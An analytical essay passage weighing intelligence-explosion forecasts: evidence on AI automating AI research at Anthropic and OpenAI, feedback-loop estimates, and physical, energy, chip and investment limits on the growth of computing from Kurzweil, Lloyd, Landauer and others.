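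This correction changes the result only a little, because Bostrom's formula counts absolute gains and only percentage gains became harder. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for 18 times the effort. By Bostrom's measure, difficulty therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. The correction lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.8, which is still high enough for an explosion.

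Thorstad's better objection to Bostrom is that growth in hardware is not the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

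Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. The feedback loop depends on how much research machines can do, which, on the chip industry's figures, could grow much more slowly than the hardware. If s is 0.2, a 33-million-fold increase in transistors raises research effort only about 30-fold, but that is enough to keep growth exponential.

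Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If machines did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster. To speed it up further, machines would have to take over part of the remaining tenth.

The best reply to Thorstad comes from economists who accept that ideas get harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several research sectors that help one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks outweigh the diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

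This refutes any argument that there will be no intelligence explosion simply because ideas are getting harder to find. It does not provide the evidence Thorstad asks for, because the simulation assumes automation instead of showing that it will happen. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a related claim that the total research labour of people and AI would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. That claim also concerns the amount of labour, not how much the labour would discover.

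### AI in AI research

The companies that build AI now use it heavily in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their figures, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's spending. All of these figures are self-reported:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of how much Claude raises their productivity | About fourfold in April 2026 |
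| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models of 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used for AI coding inside the company | 100 times larger after six months, in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

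At $600 a day, a researcher's agents cost about $150,000 over 250 working days, as much as many engineers earn. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the money. But spending and lines of code measure research inputs, and the chip industry's inputs also rose enormously while its growth rate stayed the same.

Staff estimates are also unreliable. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them.

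The top score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising in a nearly straight line. If AI were already making research much faster, the best models should be improving at an increasing rate. Either the extra effort has not yet improved released models, or it has only offset the growing difficulty of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate the strength of the loop. They hold the number of human researchers and the supply of chips fixed, and ask whether better AI could speed up progress by itself. Their calculation can be followed through one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which means that a company needs half as much computing to train an equally capable model:

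1. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. To keep up the pace after each doubling of efficiency, a company therefore needs about twice the effort. (For chips it was only 14% more.)
2. With the same chips, a doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort. This requires about 15% more research productivity per point.
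4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive, the gain would be about 9% per point.

At 9% per point, doubling efficiency adds about 48% to research effort, but it would need to add 100% for the loop to sustain itself. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough. It also describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and saving researchers' time raises total research by less than that, because research also depends on experiments.

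The recent gain per point may still be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

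An acceleration could also be short. AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at half its best possible speed. AI might also get much better at research whose results a computer can check quickly, but improve little at anything else. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a machine can become good at solving problems in general only through slow and expensive contact with the real world. W could then grow much faster for AI software while most other abilities improved at the old pace.

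For the same reason, full automation of AI research would not guarantee the explosion that Good expected. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could slow if each improvement added too little to the next round of research. The loop might also accelerate before automation is complete, especially if companies spend the revenue from better models on more chips. The calculation does not include that spending.

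If twice the effort brings twice the discoveries, the 9% estimate implies that a is currently about 0.6 for AI software. If researchers duplicate so much work that twice the effort brings only 1.4 times as many discoveries, a is about 0.8. A twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would lower these values to about 0.3 and 0.6. The evidence therefore supports a value below Kurzweil's 1, both for chips and for AI software with human researchers in charge. Nobody has yet been able to measure a for machines that do all the research themselves.

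## Where the physical and economic limits lie

Kurzweil and his critics agree that there is a limit to how far computing can grow, but because the growth is exponential, even a much higher limit would extend it only briefly. If computing doubles every two years, as price-performance has lately done, a limit a thousand times higher allows only ten more doublings, or 20 years. If Kurzweil has set the limit a trillion times too high, growth ends about 80 years sooner. His estimates can therefore be badly wrong without much effect on a forecast for 2045. No proposed limit, however, would allow a thousand years of such growth, which would multiply computing by about 10^150.

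### What a kilogram of matter could compute

Kurzweil starts with an ordinary one-kilogram rock, which contains about 10^25 atoms that constantly exchange electrons and change their spins. He estimates that their state at any moment holds at least 10^27 bits, and that each bit changes at least 10^15 times a second. That gives 10^42 calculations per second (cps), without any supply of energy. If engineers could organise the atoms to do useful work, one cold kilogram of rock could perform ten trillion times as many calculations per second as all human brains combined, even on his higher estimate of the brain's capacity.

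This figure measures how active the atoms are, but it doesn't measure how much of that activity anyone could direct. On the same basis, Kurzweil estimates the human brain's efficiency at about one part in 10^26.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived a firmer upper limit in 2000. To compute, a physical system has to change from one state to another that can be told apart from it, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change. The more energy the system has, the shorter the time. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most this many operations per second:

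2E / πħ

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

A computer could reach this limit only by converting its entire mass into energy for computation. Kurzweil compares that to a thermonuclear explosion contained in a one-litre box. Lloyd warns that the limit may never be reached, and calls Moore's law a law of human ingenuity rather than of nature. He noted that if the trend continued for two more decades, computers would process information on single atoms. Those decades have passed, and only experimental quantum computers do so.

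Kurzweil expects computing to get very close to the physical limit of 10^50 calculations per second (cps) per kilogram. He reasons that a civilisation with 10^42 cps per kilogram will be clever enough to reach 10^43, then 10^44, and so on. But by the same reasoning it would also pass 10^50, which is physically impossible, so the argument can't show where progress will stop.

More detailed designs come out much lower. Kurzweil describes two by Sandberg. "Zeus" is a ball of diamond-like carbon with nearly twice the mass of the Earth, and "Uranos" is a set of shells around the Sun that run on its light. A present-day graphics card weighs roughly a kilogram and manages around 10^15 simple calculations per second. If computing per kilogram doubled every two years from there, it would reach these levels as follows:

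| Estimate | Calculations per second per kilogram | Doublings still to come | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranos | 10^27 | 40 | 80 |
| Zeus | 10^36 | 70 | 140 |
| Kurzweil's cold computer | 10^42 | 90 | 180 |
| Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10^50 | 119 | 237 |

The highest estimate is about 5 × 10^23 times the lowest, but growth at this pace would take only three times as long to reach the highest as to reach the lowest. Even Uranos is a trillion times denser than today's hardware.

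Miniaturization could go further only with parts smaller than atoms. In one of the book's dialogues, Kurzweil has Eric Drexler object that structures on that scale would need the pressure inside a collapsed star. Kurzweil treats the idea as speculative and does not rely on it for his predicted dates.

### From the solar system to the universe

For larger computers, Kurzweil multiplies by the available mass. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun. At the hot rate of 10^50 cps per kilogram, that gives about 10^80 cps. If only one twentieth of one per cent of the matter became computers, the total would be 10^69 cps at the cold rate and 10^77 at the hot rate. He settles on a range of 10^70 to 10^80 cps, which he expects machines to reach early in the twenty-second century.

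That date depends on his double exponential, under which 1,000 dollars buys 10^60 cps by 2100. If the measured trend continues instead, with price-performance doubling every two years from its 2025 level, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10^26 cps in 2100, and computing will remain far below the solar system's capacity this century.

Kurzweil's estimate for the universe confuses how much information it can store with how fast it can compute. In the 2002 talk, he compared the 10^90-fold growth he expected over 300 years with Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold 10^90 bits. In the 2005 book, he gives 10^90 as calculations per second, again crediting Lloyd. But Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, uses 10^90 only for the bits that all matter and energy could store. He calculates separately that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

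Lloyd's formula for the speed is the energy of all the matter in the observable universe divided by ħ:

ρc² × c³t³ / ħ

Here ρ is the average density of matter, c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. With his values, this comes to about 10^102 operations per second, a trillion times Kurzweil's figure.

The mistake does not undermine Kurzweil's conclusion. He put the computing capacity of the world's machines in 2002 at millions of times less than the 10^26 cps of all human brains, which means 10^20 cps or less. Growing from 10^20 to 10^102 cps would take about 270 years at a thousandfold per decade, close to his estimate of 300, or about 545 years at one doubling every two years. Both figures assume that machines could reach all that matter in time.

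### The speed of light

If nothing travels faster than light, the volume that machines can reach grows at most as t³, where t is the number of years since they left the solar system. Its annual growth rate is then 3/t, which is 3% after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000. The volume doubles each time t grows by a factor of 1.26, so a doubling that begins after a million years takes another 260,000 years.

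Growth would be slower and less even than this. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so the machines would have almost nothing to use at first. Our galaxy is a disc roughly 1,000 light years thick. Once the machines had filled its thickness, they could spread only sideways, and their growth would be proportional to t² until they reached other galaxies.

Because of the speed of light, outward growth can continue but not exponentially. Kurzweil writes that unless there is a way around this limit, filling the universe would take billions of years rather than hundreds of years. In either case, he says, exponential growth will reach a limit in the twenty-second century, though he considers that limit an impressive one.

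Kurzweil's conjecture that there is a way around the speed-of-light limit does not affect his forecasts for this century. He discusses the possibility of using a wormhole, a tunnel that would connect distant places through a fold in space. The equations of general relativity permit wormholes, but holding one open seems to require a kind of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in quantity. In the proposal he describes, a ship would also first have to carry one end of the wormhole to the destination at less than the speed of light.

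The other possibility Kurzweil raises is changing the speed of light. He cites an analysis of a natural nuclear reactor in West Africa, which suggested that a constant related to the speed of light had shifted by 4.5 parts in 100 million over two billion years. If that shift was steady, atomic clocks should have detected it by now. Clock comparisons published in 2021 found no change, with an uncertainty about twenty times smaller than the shift he cites.

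### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A computer also needs energy, and it produces heat whenever it discards information. For example, the logical operation AND outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing information in this way releases at least a certain amount of heat. In Lloyd's explanation of the argument, the information has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

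The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is:

k_B T ln 2

T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

The world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average, enough to erase about 10^33 bits a second. If each calculation erases 1,000 bits, that allows 10^30 calculations per second, or 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains. The energy needed for erasure therefore does not prevent machines from overtaking people, even without new power stations.

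Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's H100 uses about 700 watts to perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 100,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for 17 doublings of efficiency. Conventional silicon circuits would reach their limit sooner. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that such circuits could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the best chips of the time, which is fewer than eight doublings.

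In principle a computer can avoid using the energy needed to erase bits by never erasing any. Engineers could build it from gates whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. One such gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again restores the original bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The machine computes the answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to return its memory to its starting state.

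Kurzweil relies on reversible computing for his cold computer, but he admits that it would still use some energy. Copying out the answer produces a little heat, and so does correcting errors. If one operation in ten billion goes wrong, energy use can fall by a factor of ten billion at most.

The Zeus design performs 10^61 calculations a second but can make only 2.6 × 10^32 erasures in that time, or one for every 4 × 10^28 calculations. Nobody has built hardware anywhere near that reliable. Reversible circuits also tend to produce less heat when they run more slowly, so keeping heat low requires far more circuits for the same work. Engineers have demonstrated reversible computing on a small scale, but mainstream processors still erase bits at every step.

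### Waste heat on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy supposed that energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, which makes it ten times larger every century. He calculated that the resulting heat alone would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 400 years.

The calculation is easy to repeat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Any extra heat has to leave in the same way, and the planet radiates more only by getting hotter, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If people now use about 19 terawatts, the results are:

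| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190 | 0.1 °C |
| 200 | 1,900 | 1 °C |
| 300 | 19,000 | 11 °C |
| 400 | 190,000 | 76 °C |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases and changes in clouds and ice. Better reactors or cheaper fuel would make no difference, because the heat comes from using the energy. The same physics limits Freitas's nanorobots. If energy use doubled every two years, it would rise from 19 to 190,000 terawatts in about 27 years instead of 400.

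Solar power on the ground adds less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But total sunlight is then the limit, and energy use growing 2.3% a year would pass it in about 380 years. Machines in space could radiate their heat away from the Earth, but the same growth would reach the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10^26 watts, in about 1,300 years.

Computing on Earth can keep growing after the energy supply stops growing, as long as engineers keep reducing the energy each calculation takes. It stops growing once hardware is also as efficient as it can be.

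### Whether more computing means more intelligence

These limits apply to computing, but Kurzweil's claim is about intelligence, and he often treats the two as interchangeable. For example, he writes that the machines made in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He gets that figure by dividing the machines' calculations per second by his estimate for all human brains.

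Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that speed and intelligence are different. He imagines a society of minds in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to have slowed down. If the extra computing goes into more inhabitants, the society grows but nobody becomes more intelligent. Speeding up only the minds does help, because they can think longer before they act, though there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information.

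Intelligence might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the best strategy cannot be beaten, so more computing would not improve their play. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play takes far too much computing. A program that examined every possible move would need about 35 times as much computing for each extra move it looked ahead, counting each player's move separately. Going from one brain's capacity to that of Kurzweil's cold kilogram, a 10^26-fold increase, would let it look about 17 moves further.

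For the real world, Hutter uses a measure of intelligence he helped develop. It averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI scores highest. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better programs could approach it.

A maximum intelligence score of 1 does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. If a program's score I climbs steadily towards 1, the same progress measured as 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but says a tiny lead near the top might decide who wins, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, though he can't rule it out.

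Hutter's argument weakens Kurzweil's numbers more than Kurzweil's conclusion. A billion times the computing power need not produce anything close to a billion times the intelligence. But Hutter also points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he sees no good reason why intelligence should stop at the human level.

### An energy crisis that did not arrive

Other critics expect energy to run short long before computers reach their physical limits. In 2014 Lahoz-Beltra forecast that the Internet would use all the world's electricity by about 2062 unless engineers invented a new kind of computer. He started with 1,000 exabytes of stored data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and with information technology using 2% of the world's electricity or, by his estimate, the output of 30 nuclear power stations. He expected the share to reach 66% by 2045, Kurzweil's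 date for the Singularity.

These percentages do not follow from his model. They rise linearly, by two points a year, while he assumes that data grow exponentially. He also gives the doubling time as 12 months in one place and two years in another, and the growth constant in his computer program implies about four months. If electricity use rises in step with data, going from 2% to 100% takes between five and six doublings. The Internet would then use all the world's electricity by 2015 if the doubling time is four months, by 2019 if it is 12 months, or by 2024 if it is two years.

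None of this happened, because computers needed less and less energy for the same work. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the work done in data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Lahoz-Beltra allowed for this by writing "with current technology". He thought that the Singularity might still come if computers became more efficient, and suggested using DNA memory. Engineers achieved the savings with ordinary silicon instead. But efficiency gains kept pace with demand only while demand grew moderately. In 2025 the agency expected data centres to more than double their electricity use by 2030, mainly because of AI.

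### Electricity for AI

The world's total computing capacity for AI recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI has found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. For capacity to keep growing at that pace, AI's power use therefore has to grow by about 86% a year (2.6 divided by 1.4 is 1.86).

At that rate of growth, if AI starts from 30 gigawatts, which is probably the right order of magnitude, it would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates within eight years. Starting from 60 gigawatts would bring the date forward by only about a year. Unless power stations are built at an unprecedented rate or efficiency improves much faster, the growth of AI computing has to slow by the mid-2030s.

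Slowing down is not the same as stopping, however:

| Growth in electricity for AI | Growth in chip efficiency | Computing doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 86% a year | 40% a year | 9 months |
| 15% a year | 40% a year | 17 months |
| None | 40% a year | 25 months |
| None | None | Never |

The second row uses roughly the growth rate that the International Energy Agency projected for data centres up to 2030. Even with no extra electricity, computing power would double about every two years. Computing power stops growing only in the last row, where both sources of growth have run out. If AI grew at its present pace until it needed all of today's electricity, it would have more than a thousand times its present computing power by then.

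Power supply limits the largest training runs more tightly than it limits AI computing as a whole. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that a single run could need between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continued. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but they then have to send large amounts of data between them.

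The computing used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than total AI computing capacity, so each new run takes a larger share. At these growth rates, if the largest run uses 2% of that capacity today, the largest run in about seven years would use all of it.

### Chips, memory and money

In 2024 Epoch AI examined how long the computation used to train AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chip production would likely limit growth before a shortage of data did. It expected chip production to be limited mainly by packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of the fast memory itself.

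Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. From late 2025, demand from AI contributed to a shortage that more than doubled the price of ordinary computer memory within months. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new memory plant takes years to build. Such a shortage delays growth but eases when the new plants open. Shortages of gas turbines, transformers and grid connections also delay growth and then ease as supply expands.

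Chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, so for computing to grow 2.6-fold a year, spending has to rise by roughly 73% a year. If spending on AI computing started at 500 billion dollars a year, roughly what the largest technology companies now invest, and grew at that rate, it would equal all investment in the world economy after seven or eight years and the whole world's output after about ten. Spending growth would have to slow well before then. If spending then grew by 5% a year, in line with a healthy economy, and chips kept improving at the same rate, computing would still double about every 18 months.

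Spending could also fall, whereas the speed of light and Landauer's limit can only stop computing from improving further. Investors pay for new data centres because they expect the revenue to cover the cost. If revenue falls short, they may stop before a shortage of power or chips forces them to, as investors in fibre-optic networks did after 2000.

How high spending can go depends mainly on what the machines can do. Workers worldwide earn something like 60 trillion dollars a year. Machines that could do a large part of that work would justify investment far beyond today's level, while machines that only help office workers would not.
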